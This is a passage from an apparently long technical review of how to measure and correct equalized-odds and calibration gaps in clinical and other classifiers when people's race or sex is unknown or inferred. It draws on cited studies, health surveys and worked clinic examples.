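Equal error rates are not always the right goal. Older women have more breast cancer, so forcing a screening model to have the same FPR at every age might make it miss more of their cancers. For such cases, *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups* (Bharti, Clemens-Sewall and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to two other criteria for models that output a risk between 0 and 1. Multiaccuracy requires predicted risks to match actual outcomes on average in every group, and multicalibration requires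 this at each level of predicted risk within every group.

For either criterion and any one group,

true violation ≤ violation measured with estimated labels + min{ e, √(MSE × e) },

where e is the share of people whom the group classifier wrongly includes in or leaves out of the group, and MSE is the mean squared error of the predicted risks. The violation is the average error in predicted risk over the whole population, counting people outside the group as zero. Each mislabelled person can change the total by at most 1, which explains the first term in the braces. The second is smaller when the risk model is more accurate than the group labels. Bharti and colleagues prove that this bound is also tight.

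The formula needs no condition like Assumption 1, and it works for many overlapping groups, such as Asian women. With the clinic's 99.6% accurate labels, it adds 0.004, which for a 20% minority means an average error in predicted risk of two percentage points. With the 80% accurate labels and a model that gives everyone a 10% risk, it adds 0.13, which is more than the share of patients who have diabetes.

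The experiments hid race, sex or both. The table gives the limit on a decision tree's multicalibration violation before and after an adjustment. The adjustment repeatedly finds the estimated group and risk level with the largest error and corrects the predictions there.

| Data | Hidden attribute | Highest label error among the main groups | Limit before | Limit after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income over $50,000, California | Race | 12% (white women) | 0.21 | 0.13 |
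| Public health insurance, California | Sex | 8% (women) | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Fluid around the lungs, 127,118 chest X-rays | Race and sex | 9% (white patients) | 0.42 | 0.13 |

The estimated labels for sex in the insurance data were fairly accurate, partly because the census asks about giving birth in the past year. The adjustment helped only the decision trees, since the other models were already well calibrated. On the X-rays, a linear model and a neural network had violations of about 0.03 when measured with estimated labels, but the upper limits on their true violations were 0.11 and 0.12, mostly because of label errors.

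For small groups, these limits are less informative than they look. A group's violation can't exceed its share of the population, so any group with a share under 13% automatically meets a limit of 0.13. Multicalibration also doesn't limit the equalized-odds gap. If the clinic had poorer records for its minority patients, a well-calibrated model would give most of them a risk close to the group's average, and few of those with diabetes would score high enough to be flagged.

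## How are these estimates checked against public health surveys?

The clinic cannot check these estimates on its own patients because it does not know their groups. A researcher can check them on people whose groups are known, by hiding the groups, estimating the gap and comparing the estimate with the true gap. Public health surveys suit this well because they record each person's answers about race, sex and health, and the agencies that run them publish the individual answers without names.

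Surveys also record self-reported race, which Wastvedt and colleagues call the gold standard. Administrative records can differ greatly from self-reports. The review *The dilemma of using racial and ethnic categories in biomedical research* cites a study in 24 US states and Puerto Rico in which datasets that had assigned race in other ways, including by algorithm, misclassified more than 80% of people who described themselves as American Indian or Alaska Native. The review also describes Scottish health records whose poor ethnicity data hid a 68% higher risk of COVID-19 among Gypsy/Travellers.

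### Four American surveys

Four US government surveys record both group and health for each person.

| Survey | People per year | Method | Health outcomes | Smallest area in the public files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioral Risk Factor Surveillance System (BRFSS) | More than 400,000 adults | Telephone | Self-reported | State |
| National Health Interview Survey (NHIS) | About 30,000 adults | Mostly home interviews | Self-reported | Region (one of four) |
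| Medical Expenditure Panel Survey (MEPS) | 20,000 to 30,000 | Repeated interviews over two years with households from the NHIS | Reported conditions, care used and its cost | Region |
| National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) | About 5,000 | Home interview, physical examination and laboratory tests | Self-reported and measured | Whole country |

BRFSS is the largest survey but has the weakest outcome data, while NHANES has the best outcome data but the smallest sample. Suppose a minority makes up a fifth of each sample, 13% of people have diabetes, and a classifier detects 60% of the minority's cases. BRFSS would include about 10,400 minority respondents with diabetes, giving a standard error of half a percentage point for the true positive rate (TPR). NHANES would include at most about 130, even if all its participants were adults, giving a standard error of over four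 points.

None of the four surveys' public files contain surnames or addresses, so researchers cannot use them to test BISG directly. Only the BRFSS file identifies states, and fifty states give few data points for a regression across areas. Approved researchers can use finer geography from some of these surveys in secure data centres. The public files are better suited to methods that use group totals, or proxies such as income, education and type of insurance.

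Researchers who know how accurate BISG is for each group could work around the missing names by giving every respondent a simulated group probability with the same accuracy. But unless they also simulate neighbourhoods, the errors in those probabilities would be unrelated to respondents' health or medical care. Every estimator that assumes the errors are unrelated would then look good, even though this is the assumption most in doubt.

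### Hiding the group and recovering the gap

A test on one of these surveys would go as follows.

1. Split the respondents at random. Use one part to train a classifier, or take an existing classifier and skip this step.
2. Run the classifier on the other part and flag everyone above a cut-off.
3. Calculate each group's true TPR and FPR from the recorded race or sex.
4. Delete the group, keeping only what an auditor would have. For the method that uses totals, this is each group's size, base rate and share flagged. For the method that combines two datasets, it is one file with predictions and outcomes, another with groups, and some proxies in both.
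5. Estimate the gap, with an interval for its uncertainty.
6. Repeat the procedure on many random samples and compare the estimates with the truth.

*Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) illustrates the first two steps. It trains models of diabetes risk on four two-year cycles of NHANES, from 2011 to 2018, and discusses offering screening to everyone whose risk is above 1.5%. About one in ten Americans has type 2 diabetes, so a cut-off this low would flag most people who have it in every group. The TPR gap would probably be small even if the model were flawed, and most of the difference between groups would appear in the FPR. The researcher should therefore repeat the test at several cut-offs.

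The last step needs more than one measure of success. Bias is the average error over the samples, and root-mean-square error also includes the scatter of the estimates around their average. Coverage is the share of samples whose interval contains the true gap, which should be about 95% for a 95% interval.

These measures can disagree. In the clinic example where patients have group probabilities of 80% or 5%, the true TPR gap is −0.20. Repeated samples of 1,000 patients with diabetes would give roughly the following results.

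| Method | Average result | Root-mean-square error | Coverage | Width of interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted estimator | −0.11 | 0.09 | 11% | 0.11 |
| Linear estimator | −0.20 | 0.05 | 95% | 0.19 |
| Range with no assumption about detection | −0.40 to +0.10 | – | Nearly 100% | At least 0.50 |

The weighted estimator has the narrowest intervals, but they almost always exclude the true value. The range nearly always contains it but doesn't show which group is worse off. The linear estimator does best only because, in this example, detection depends on the group and not on the proxies.

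*Access Denied* (2025), a study of the data that auditors need, counts how often an estimate leads to the wrong conclusion: reporting a disparity that does not exist, missing one that does, or naming the wrong group as disadvantaged. It used census data on public health insurance for 221,702 New York residents and a dataset on reoffending. The models trained on these data had fairly small racial disparities, so the study also created versions with large ones. Testing only on nearly fair models would favor any method that always reports a gap near zero.

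### Where the estimators have been tested

The researchers who developed the main estimators tested them on other data, not on the four surveys.

| Method | Data used to compare estimate and truth | Quantity compared |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound from group totals (Sabato and colleagues) | 1990 census, Adult, COMPAS | Unfairness, which combines TPR and FPR |
| Regression across areas (Kuriwaki and McCartan) | Voter file and ballots | Party registration and votes |
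| Ranges from two datasets (Kallus and colleagues) | Mortgages and warfarin patients | Approval rates and TPR |
| Narrower ranges using a small labelled sample (Elzayn and colleagues) | Voters in six states | Flag rates, TPR and FPR |
| Corrected group labels (Awasthi and colleagues) | Adult and footballers | TPR |
| Sensitivity analysis for group probabilities (Wastvedt and colleagues) | Simulated people | Error rates |
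| BIRDiE (McCartan and colleagues) | Voter file | Party registration |
| Limit from label error rates (Bharti and colleagues) | Chest X-rays, footballers, census data | TPR and FPR |

Only the warfarin and X-ray tests used medical data, and neither dataset is a sample of the general population. The closest equivalent to a survey test is the 1990 census experiment by Sabato and colleagues. Someone could repeat it with BRFSS, using the state as the group and diabetes as the outcome. The same paper does use a large public health file of 3.8 million US births in 2017 to measure the unfairness of classifiers that predict the type of delivery, with the mother's race as one of the attributes. That experiment started from each group's full confusion matrix, so it does not show how accurate estimates from totals would have been.

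*RISED* (2026), a set of checks for clinical models before deployment, evaluated diabetes models on the 2023 NHIS and the 2021–2023 NHANES, but it did not hide anyone's group. A randomly chosen respondent with diabetes received a higher score than one without it 84% of the time in the NHIS and 96% of the time in NHANES. A model as accurate as the one on NHANES leaves little room for an equalized-odds gap, so the NHIS would probably be the harder test.

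*BaBE* (2023) hides a variable in NHANES and then measures equal opportunity, but the hidden variable is one that explains the outcome, while group membership stays visible. According to the paper, its method could not estimate the hidden variable accurately for every individual but could recover the overall distribution. That is encouraging for audits, which need only group rates, but estimating hidden group membership is a different problem.

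Even a close match between estimate and truth can be weak evidence if the test includes too few people to tell a good estimator from a poor one. *Coarsening Latent-Class Probabilities* (2026) hid race in the Adult census data and estimated income differences between racial groups, controlling for age, education and sex. For the combination of groups that could be estimated best, the result was 0.034, against 0.028 with the true labels. But the standard error was 0.017, so the estimate was also compatible with differences from about 0.001 to 0.067.

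### How much the gap moves by chance

The true gap in such a test also varies from one run to the next, because training a model involves random choices, such as which rows to sample, that are determined by a number called the seed. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, measured this effect using the American Community Survey, the Census Bureau's large annual household survey. For each of four prediction tasks (income, employment, public health insurance and moving home), the audit compared five ways of training or adjusting a model and recommended the best on a given criterion. Tomar then changed the seed, or hid between 20% and 100% of the group labels during training and adjustment, and checked whether the recommendation changed.

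Hiding labels changed the recommendation in 37.3% of comparisons, and changing the seed changed it in 53.8%, even with every label present. When the recommended model was the one with the smallest equalized-odds gap among models of similar accuracy, a new seed changed the recommendation two-thirds of the time. These effects are not quite comparable, because a new seed also drew a new sample of people, whereas hiding labels left the sample unchanged. Tomar acknowledges that the seed would have less effect if the sample were held fixed.

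Tomar counted the recommendations that changed, not how far the gap moved, but other counts in the paper allow a rough estimate. In 2,714 cases, a race or sex gap was at least one percentage point smaller in one run of an ordinary model than in another. If Tomar compared every pair of runs for both attributes, on both equalized odds and demographic parity, there were 4,480 comparisons, and the gap moved by at least a point in about 60% of them.

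Part of this variation comes from measuring the gap across many groups. Tomar subtracts the lowest group rate from the highest, among all groups with at least 25 people in the test data. If five groups all had a true TPR of 0.70 and each had 50 people with the condition, sampling error alone would separate the highest and lowest measured rates by about 0.15. When Tomar divided people by both race and sex, the group with the lowest accuracy also differed between two runs 58% of the time.

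A researcher testing an estimator should therefore report both its error and how much the true gap varies between runs, because an error of one point means little if the true gap varies by that much anyway. Tomar's study always used the true labels to calculate the gaps, so it does not test the estimators. Its result for hidden labels concerns the choice of model, not the accuracy of an estimated gap.

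### Weights, clusters and small groups

NHANES oversamples people aged 60 and over, African Americans and Hispanics to produce reliable figures for each group. Each respondent has a weight, roughly the number of Americans that person represents. Rates calculated without the weights describe the sample rather than the country. For example, if a diabetes model detects a larger share of cases in older people, an unweighted TPR would be too high for any group whose older members NHANES has oversampled.

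*BaBE* attributes the small difference in outcomes between racial groups in its NHANES data to the survey's oversampling of some groups. That seems doubtful, because sampling more members of a group does not by itself change the group's average outcome. Oversampling does change each group's share of the people with the condition, and several estimators need that share.

NHANES and the NHIS also interview people in a limited number of places. People in the same place tend to have similar health and similar doctors, so a second respondent there adds less information than one from elsewhere. If clustering doubles the variance, the standard error of the minority's TPR in the NHANES example rises from 4.3 to 6.1 points. The standard error of the gap would be between six and seven points, so the "true" gap of −0.20 would be uncertain by about 13 points either way. Researchers who repeat the test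 need to resample whole areas, because random samples of individuals miss this extra uncertainty.

Combining survey years helps, but small groups remain a problem. At the NHIS's diagnosed diabetes rate of 11.2%, a group that makes up 1% of 30,000 respondents would have about 34 people with the disease, and the standard error of its TPR would be more than eight percentage points. BRFSS is large enough for most groups, but it relies entirely on self-reported health data.

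### When people misreport their health

NHANES makes it possible to compare people's interview answers with their test results. In *Using Machine Learning Methods to Identify Potential Construct Validity and Measurement Error*, Earp, Rossen and colleagues (2024) made this comparison for diabetes, using data from 2015 to March 2020. They counted people as having diabetes if a blood test put their average sugar level at or above 6.5%, or if they took prescription medicine for the disease. They compared this with whether people said in an interview that a doctor had ever told them they had diabetes. They then used a regression tree, which repeatedly splits people into subgroups, to search for the subgroups where the two measures differed most.

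| Condition | Direction of misreporting | Largest significant error in a subgroup |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | Too few reports | 6.4 points: aged 50–64, Hispanic, Black or other non-white, without public insurance |
| High blood pressure | Too few among older people, too many among younger | 8.8 points too few: men aged 65 and over, except Black men |
| High cholesterol | Too many reports | 8.0 points too many: men aged 35–49 |
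| Smoking | Too few reports | Up to 25.3 points too few |

For diabetes, the only statistically significant subgroup was defined partly by race. Earp and colleagues left out the survey weights because they were looking for errors within the sample, so these figures are not national estimates. The smoking result partly reflects a narrow question that counted only daily cigarette smokers.

The equalized-odds gap computed from a survey can be a wrong benchmark when some respondents don't know they have the disease. Suppose the clinic's patients answer a survey, and 50 of the 200 minority patients with diabetes and 80 of the 800 majority patients with diabetes don't know they have it. People without a diagnosis usually have thinner medical records, so the model flags only 15 of the 50 and 40 of the 80.

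| | Real diabetes | Self-reported diabetes |
|---|---|---|
| Minority TPR | 120/200 = 0.60 | 105/150 = 0.70 |
| Majority TPR | 640/800 = 0.80 | 600/720 = 0.83 |
| TPR gap | −0.20 | −0.13 |
| FPR gap | +0.05 | +0.05 |

The survey would give a TPR gap of −0.13, when the real gap is −0.20. If a test used the survey figure as the truth, an estimator that returned the real gap would score worse than one that reproduced the survey's mistake. The FPR gap hardly changes, because there are few undiagnosed patients compared with the thousands who don't have diabetes.

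A researcher could run the same test twice on NHANES, once with the measured outcome and once with the reported one. The difference between the two results would show how far to trust a test on the larger surveys, at least for conditions that NHANES measures.

### People who don't answer, and people who aren't like the patients

If refusal to take part in a survey depends on both group and health, the gap between groups among respondents will differ from the gap in the population. This is hard to check because researchers need to know the race of people who never answered. *Triangulating Differential Nonresponse by Race in a Telephone Survey* estimated race for everyone the survey tried to reach and compared participants with the rest. One of its two methods tended to label Black participants as white, the same kind of error that auditors would use the survey to study, so the researchers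 had to adjust for it first.

A hide-and-recover test also gives estimators better inputs than a real audit would. The researcher calculates the group totals, or the link between proxies and group, from the same respondents in the test, so these figures match the test data. A real auditor takes them from another year or population.

Suppose the clinic has correctly estimated that 6% of its minority patients have diabetes and are flagged. Dividing by the true base rate of 10% gives a TPR of 0.60. If the auditor instead uses a survey's figure of 8.5%, which is too low because the survey is out of date or misses undiagnosed cases, the TPR is 0.71. With the majority's TPR still at 0.80, the estimated gap would shrink from 0.20 to 0.09. A researcher could include this kind of error in a test by taking the totals from the 2023 NHIS and the classifier's predictions from the 2024 NHIS, which interviewed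 different people.

De Paolis Kaluza, Tholeti and colleagues, in *Are Your Fairness Metrics Accurate?*, propose a correction for labelled data that do not represent the people a classifier will serve. They assume that people with the condition fall into several overlapping types, as do people without it. Each type looks the same in the labelled data and in the target population, but the mix of types differs. An algorithm estimates both mixes and reweights the labelled people to match the target. If urban hospitals supplied most of the records, for instance, the types common in rural areas would get more weight.

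De Paolis Kaluza and colleagues tested their correction method on synthetic data, then applied it to tools that predict whether a genetic variant causes disease, but they did not test it on a health survey. The method needs a representative file with features and groups but no outcomes, and one version works when the labelled data contain no groups. In principle, a clinic that records outcomes but not groups could use a survey as the representative file. The survey would have to contain the same features as the clinic's records and represent the clinic's patients, which a national survey may not do.

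### Health records as a test

Health records contain real patients' names, addresses and diagnoses, and many eventually include race, so researchers can use them to study what happens when the group is missing for ordinary administrative reasons. *Bias Delayed is Bias Denied?* (Gosciak, Koenecke and colleagues, 2025) studied 5.3 million adults in a registry of more than 1,000 US primary care practices. Race reached the registry late for 73% of them, and at least 60 days late for over half.

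The registry dates each update, so the researchers could reconstruct what an analyst would have found at any earlier time. They took 1.8 million patients from the first quarter of 2018. Just after the quarter ended, the registry had race for only 59% of them. The researchers compared rates calculated from that 59% with rates for all the patients once race was complete, using the same health data for both.

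| Outcome | Average error in group rates (points) | Average error in gaps between groups (points) | Did estimated race significantly reduce the error in gaps? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.8 | 0.6 | Yes |
| High blood pressure | 1.5 | 1.1 | No |
| Depression | 0.9 | 0.6 | No |
| Depression screening | 1.0 | 0.9 | No |
| Electrocardiogram | 3.9 | 2.1 | Yes |
| Blood-sugar test | 4.8 | 1.3 | Yes |

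Patients whose race data arrived late were older, visited more often and were less healthy, so the early figures were mostly too low. Because they were too low for nearly every group, the gaps between groups were less wrong than the rates. The errors were larger in smaller places. In individual practices, 13% of the group rates were off by more than ten percentage points. In Arkansas, an early analysis would have found almost no difference in high blood pressure between Hispanic patients and Asian and Pacific Islander patients, when the real difference was over five percentage points.

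For the last column, Gosciak and colleagues used BIFSG, a version of BISG that adds first names, and weighted each patient by the resulting probabilities. This often overestimated minority groups' rates. It improved the rate estimates on average for all six outcomes, but improved the gap estimates significantly for only three.

This test is more realistic than deleting race from a survey at random, because the missing patients differ from the others in ways that matter. However, the researchers had to leave out about 900,000 patients whose race never arrived or was unreadable. The test also measures how common conditions and procedures are, not a classifier's error rates. An early estimate of the TPR gap would be wrong if patients with late records were easier or harder to diagnose and this effect differed between groups.

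Cheng, Gallegos and colleagues (2023), in *How Redundant are Redundant Encodings?*, used the same registry to test how well records predict race. They kept the 5.2 million of 7.7 million patients who had a surname and a self-reported race. Given the same names and places, a random forest, which averages many decision trees, predicted race better than BIFSG, mainly because it was better at identifying minority patients. It did better partly because, unlike BIFSG, it does not assume that names and places are unrelated within a group.

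They then added more than 1,000 other features, including diagnoses, procedures, allergies, vital signs and insurance. These added little information about race beyond names and addresses, and the predictions remained noisy. A hospital with long patient histories may therefore get only slightly better proxies than one with only names and addresses. Images may be more informative, as Cheng and colleagues cite work in which models identified patients' race from X-rays with high accuracy.

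The random forest also needs patients of known race to learn from, and these may differ from the patients whose race is missing. *Handling Missing Race and Ethnicity in an EHR-Based Study* used personal details and neighbourhood data to predict race in a study of 5,309 children at two Atlanta hospitals. On 554 children whose recorded race the researchers had held back, four methods were right between 74% and 84% of the time, and they did worst on the "Other" category. In the primary care registry, the patients with late records were older and sicker than the rest, so a method's accuracy on complete records may overstate its accuracy on patients whose race is missing.

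## How much accuracy is lost when a classifier is corrected with estimated labels?

The standard correction for an equalized-odds gap requires each person's group label. A clinic without group records can use estimated labels instead. Its classifier may then lose little accuracy, mainly because the correction leaves much of the true gap in place.

### Equalizing the rates by flipping predictions

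The correction that Hardt and colleagues propose leaves the trained model alone and changes some of its predictions afterwards, a step known as post-processing. The new prediction depends only on the old prediction and the group. In each group, a patient whom the model flagged keeps the flag with probability p₁, and a patient whom it did not flag gets one with probability p₀. The group's rates become

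- new TPR = p₁ × TPR + p₀ × (1 − TPR);
- new FPR = p₁ × FPR + p₀ × (1 − FPR).

On a plot with FPR on the horizontal axis and TPR on the vertical, the rates that a group can reach fill a parallelogram. Its corners are (0, 0), (1, 1), the model's rates for that group, and the rates it would have if every prediction were reversed. Equalized odds requires a point that lies in both groups' parallelograms. The rates and the expected loss are linear in the four probabilities, so a linear program finds the shared point with the lowest expected loss.

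The clinic has to decide how to weigh missed cases against false alarms. Its model makes 1,230 errors in 10,000 patients, whereas flagging nobody would make only 1,000. Minimizing total errors would therefore mean flagging nobody, which satisfies equalized odds but finds no cases of diabetes. If the clinic counts a missed case as nine false alarms, the fair classifier with the lowest weighted error has a TPR of 0.60 and an FPR of 0.15, which are the minority's existing rates. Any weight between about 2.3 and 19 gives the same result.

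The program leaves the minority's predictions unchanged, so no minority patient is better off and all the lost accuracy comes from the majority. In the majority, it keeps 73% of the flags and randomly flags 8.6% of the unflagged patients. The majority's detected cases fall from 640 to 480, and its false alarms rise from 720 to 1,080.

Hardt and colleagues see this as an incentive for the decision-maker to collect better data, since the decision-maker bears the losses from poor predictions. In a clinic, though, much of the harm falls on the majority patients whose diabetes goes undetected. Applying a different cut-off for each group to the model's underlying scores can lose less accuracy than correcting its yes-or-no flags, because a score carries more information.

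### The same correction with estimated labels

Now suppose the clinic uses the group classifier that is right for 80% of each group and makes mistakes unrelated to the diabetes model's predictions. With its labels, the TPRs are 0.70 and 0.79 and the FPRs are 0.125 and 0.103. The measured gap is smaller, so the program changes fewer predictions. It keeps 88% of the labelled majority's flags and adds flags to 3.9% of that group's unflagged patients.

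| Correction | Minority TPR | Majority TPR | True TPR gap | Cases found | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.80 | −0.20 | 760 | 990 | 87.7% |
| True labels throughout | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 600 | 1,350 | 82.5% |
| Estimated labels to set the probabilities, true labels to apply them | 0.60 | 0.71 | −0.11 | 688 | 1,152 | 85.4% |
| Estimated labels throughout | 0.59 | 0.73 | −0.14 | 700 | 1,125 | 85.8% |
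| Estimated labels throughout, allowing for their error rates | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0 | 562 | 1,436 | 81.3% |

Three kinds of loss are easy to confuse here.

- The error in the measured gap is the difference between the −0.09 that the labels show and the true −0.20. It is a measurement error and costs no accuracy by itself.
- The accuracy lost to fairness is the fall from 87.7% to 82.5%, which happens even with perfect labels.
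- The extra accuracy lost because the labels are estimated is the further fall from 82.5% to 81.3%. It shows up only when both corrections close the true gap.

Correcting a classifier with estimated group labels as if they were true gives 85.8% accuracy, which is higher than correcting it with true labels. However, 70% of the TPR gap remains, even though the gap measured with the estimated labels is zero. Comparing the accuracy of two corrected models is not very informative unless their true gaps are equal.

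### When correcting on wrong labels still helps

Awasthi, Kleindessner and Morgenstern (2019), in *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information*, worked out when this correction is at least sure to do no harm. They study the third row of the table, where the labels are wrong while the program sets the probabilities, but the true group is known when it applies them. An employer might be in this position if it trained on unreliable data but could ask each applicant. They prove that neither the TPR gap nor the FPR gap can grow under two conditions:

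- Among people with the same true group and the same outcome, label mistakes are unrelated to the model's predictions.
- Among people with the condition, the two groups' label error rates add up to at most 100%, with neither at 100%. The same must hold among people without the condition.

If the error rates add up to less than 100%, any gap shrinks. With perfect labels, none of the gap can remain, and the share that can remain rises with the error rates. The clinic's error rates add up to 40%, and its TPR gap shrinks from −0.20 to −0.11. The fourth row covers a clinic that never learns the true group, a case that Awasthi and colleagues leave to future work.

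Both conditions matter, because Awasthi and colleagues construct cases in which a moderate violation of the first, or a minimal violation of the second, makes the gap grow. The gap can also grow in the clinic example. In the version with better records in minority areas, the estimated labels gave a TPR gap of +0.06 when the true gap was −0.20. If the label mistakes among healthy patients are unrelated to the predictions, the program would remove about 7% of the flags from the patients labelled minority, and the true gap would widen to −0.22.

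Their result on accuracy is less general. If the model flags people with the condition more often than people without it in both groups, correcting it with imperfect group labels usually produces no more errors than correcting it with true ones. They prove this only for a balanced case, where the four combinations of group and outcome are equally common and the labels are equally accurate for each. They conjectured in an early version of the paper that it always holds, but a simulation then produced a counterexample in which a little label noise raised the error from 0.400 to 0.407.

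Another test of the correction used data from 1,885 people who had reported their drug use. One model predicted whether a person had used a given drug in the past decade, and another predicted the person's sex from neuroticism and agreeableness scores. The second model was wrong 40% of the time. The table gives averages over 200 runs, with gaps as absolute values.

| Drug | TPR gap, before → after correcting on guessed sex | FPR gap, before → after correcting on guessed sex | Error, uncorrected | Error, guessed sex | Error, true sex |
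|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amphetamines | 0.085 → 0.076 | 0.106 → 0.065 | 31.7% | 33.9% | 35.2% |
| Benzodiazepines | 0.074 → 0.064 | 0.132 → 0.100 | 35.1% | 36.9% | 39.0% |
| Cannabis | 0.092 → 0.091 | 0.052 → 0.073 | 21.4% | 22.7% | 25.5% |

Correcting the classifier with estimated sex lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 2.2 percentage points, compared with 3.5 to 4.1 with true sex. The loss was smaller mostly because the correction did little. With labels this poor, the measured gap between groups of equal size is only about a fifth of the true gap, and the correction barely changed the TPR gaps. For cannabis, the FPR gap grew with both estimated and true labels, so Awasthi and colleagues attribute the increase to small samples.

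In another test, they artificially changed labels in the COMPAS and Adult data. When they changed labels only for people the model had misclassified, which breaks the first condition, the gap on Adult rose sharply even at moderate noise.

### Correcting for the worst case

Bharti and colleagues aim for something else, the smallest possible limit on the true gap given the group classifier's error rates. In their bound, the true gap lies between B − C₁ and B + C₀. The larger of the two absolute values is smallest when the range is centred on zero, so their Theorem 2 requires

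B = (C₁ − C₀) ÷ 2.

If the group classifier mislabels equal numbers of minority and majority members, C₁ equals C₀ and B is the measured gap. The best correction is then the ordinary one, which equalizes the rates across the estimated groups. If the two kinds of mistake are not equally common, the best classifier has unequal rates across the estimated groups.

Suppose the clinic's more accurate group classifier makes 40 mistakes, all by labelling majority patients as minority. The clinic has equalized the measured TPRs at 0.80, so the model detects 160 of the 200 patients with diabetes labelled minority and 640 of the 800 labelled majority. If the 40 mislabelled patients all have diabetes and the model missed them, the true minority TPR is 160/160 and the majority TPR is 640/840, a gap (minority minus majority) of +0.24. If they all have diabetes and the model detected them, the gap is 120/160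 − 680/840 = −0.06. Lowering the TPR of patients labelled minority to 0.73 shifts the range to between −0.15 and +0.15, which reduces the largest possible gap from 0.24 to 0.15.

This protection may not be worthwhile. If the mistakes are unrelated to diabetes, equal measured rates would leave almost no true gap, while the "optimal" rates would leave the minority about seven points behind. The clinic would detect fewer minority cases in order to guard against an unlikely pattern of mistakes. Bharti and colleagues acknowledge that the ordinary correction can have the smaller true gap in their results, but reply that a developer without true labels can't observe this.

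Their method is a modified version of the linear program. It attaches the four probabilities to the estimated groups and replaces the requirement of equal rates with the condition above, once for the TPR and once for the FPR. It also keeps the detected and missed counts large enough for the bound to apply. (The program as printed has two signs the wrong way round, while Theorem 2 has them right.)

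In simulations with 4% of labels wrong, the ordinary correction and the modified program gave nearly the same limits when the mistakes were balanced. When all the mistakes went one way, the ordinary correction gave a higher limit on the FPR gap than no correction at all, and the modified program gave much lower limits. On the chest X-rays, where 1.5% of images wrongly received one sex label and 0.8% the other, the modified program cut the limit on the TPR gap from 0.10 to 0.06.

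Bharti and colleagues plot the drop in accuracy but do not list the values. They measure it with a loss that is lowest when TPR − FPR is highest. This loss rose after both corrections, and most after theirs, though they describe the increase as minimal. They do not claim that the increase would be acceptable for a diagnostic tool.

### Labels made noisy on purpose

Group labels are sometimes made inaccurate on purpose to protect privacy. *Fair Learning with Private Demographic Data* (Mozannar, Ohannessian and Srebro, 2020) proposes collecting group membership by randomized response, in which people report their true group with a fixed probability and otherwise report another one. If the clinic's 80% accurate labels came from such a survey, they would automatically meet the first of Awasthi and colleagues' conditions, and the clinic would know their error rates exactly.

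Mozannar and colleagues prove that a classifier that ignores the noisy label satisfies equalized odds on the noisy labels exactly when it does so on the true ones. Post-processing consults the label for every decision, so it loses this guarantee, as the fourth row of the clinic's table shows. Their method has two steps, each using half the data:

1. Train a classifier that has roughly equal error rates across the noisy groups but doesn't take the label as an input.
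2. Recover that classifier's true group rates from the known noise, as in the confusion-matrix correction. Then choose the post-processing probabilities so that the true rates match, allowing for the fact that some people will receive the treatment meant for the other group.

The second step produced the last row of the clinic's table. On the Adult data, the two-step classifier had a smaller gap between men and women than the one-step version at every level of privacy. It was also less accurate, though the difference in accuracy shrank as the labels became less noisy.

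Stronger privacy requires much more data. For two groups, the guaranteed upper limit on the gap grows with the square of a penalty that is 1.33 when people tell the truth 80% of the time and 5.5 when they do so 55% of the time. Keeping the same limit would take about 290 times as many people at 55% as at 80%. The limit is too loose to use in practice, because the clinic would need more than a trillion patients to guarantee a gap below 0.1 with 95% confidence.

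LinkedIn's measurement system now uses randomized answers to estimate disparities, but not to correct a model. Research on correction has moved towards methods that need no group label when the model is in use. This matters for lenders because US law forbids using race as an input to consumer lending models (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2022, *Multiaccurate Proxies for Downstream Fairness*).

In their set-up, an organisation that holds group labels trains a proxy for others to use when training classifiers. The proxy gives each person a number instead of a label. For every classifier a developer might choose, the average of these numbers among the people it misclassifies must match the true group share among them, after scaling for group size. A classifier with equal error rates according to the proxy then has nearly equal error rates for the true groups, even if the proxy is poor at predicting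 any one person's group. The organisation needs to know in advance either sample outcomes for the developers' tasks or the kind of rule that generates those outcomes.

### Six corrections compared

Post-processing may be unusually sensitive to errors in group labels. *Impact on bias mitigation algorithms to variations in inferred sensitive attribute uncertainty* (2025) compared it with five other corrections, which change either the training data or the training itself. The study simulated group labels of varying accuracy for COMPAS and for 30,000 credit-card customers. In another test, which predicted the party of 736 politicians, it used three existing models to guess each politician's sex from their tweets.

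With labels that were right about 75% of the time, all six methods made the predictions fairer, and balanced accuracy (the average of the TPR and the true-negative rate) stayed within 2%. Label errors did the most harm to post-processing and to resampling the training data, and the least to a method that adjusts the input features so that their distributions match across groups. Among the politicians, the ratio of the two sexes' rates of favourable predictions was 0.52 without correction. Correction raised it to at most 0.73 with guessed sex, and post-processing with true sex raised it to 0.94.

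The researchers advise using inferred labels only if they are at least 75% accurate, but that threshold is not a safe guide for equalized-odds audits. The study measured fairness by the ratio of favourable predictions, not by error rates. Its simulated mistakes were random within each group, which is the easy case, and the politicians' test set had only about 147 people. In the clinic, an audit using labels with 75% accuracy would measure only 35% of the true TPR gap, because the minority is small.

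### Removing group information without any labels

Lin and Booth (2026), in *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*, assume that nobody's group is known. Their method sorts people into hidden groups by patterns in chosen features, such as age and marital status. It then subtracts the part of every feature that the hidden group predicts and trains a model on what remains, with a penalty if predictions still differ between the groups.

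They derive how much predictive power the subtraction removes. In the simplest case, one feature predicts a numerical outcome with slope β. The feature's average differs by μ between two groups, one of which makes up a share p of the population, and its variance within each group is σ². If V is the total variance of the outcome, the share of it that the feature explains is

- before: β² × [p(1 − p)μ² + σ²] ÷ V;
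- after: β² × σ² ÷ V.

The loss is the share of the outcome's variance that comes from the difference between the groups' averages. With a 20% minority, a slope of 1, and a variance of 1 both within groups and for the noise in the outcome, the share of variance explained falls from 54% to 46% if the groups' averages differ by 1. If they differ by 3, it falls from 71% to 29%.

This calculation uses the true groups, so it measures the accuracy lost to the fairness correction but not the additional loss from estimating the groups, which Lin and Booth leave for future work. The subtraction also removes more than equalized odds requires. If the minority has more diabetes because it has higher blood sugar, removing that difference makes the predictions worse, even though a perfect test would satisfy equalized odds without any correction.

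Their experiments give a rough idea of the cost in practice. "Largest gap" is the larger of the TPR and FPR gaps.

| Data and groups | Model | Accuracy | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | No correction | 85.6% | 0.046 |
| | Constrained with true groups | 84.5% | 0.040 |
| | Hidden groups | 83.7% | 0.025 |
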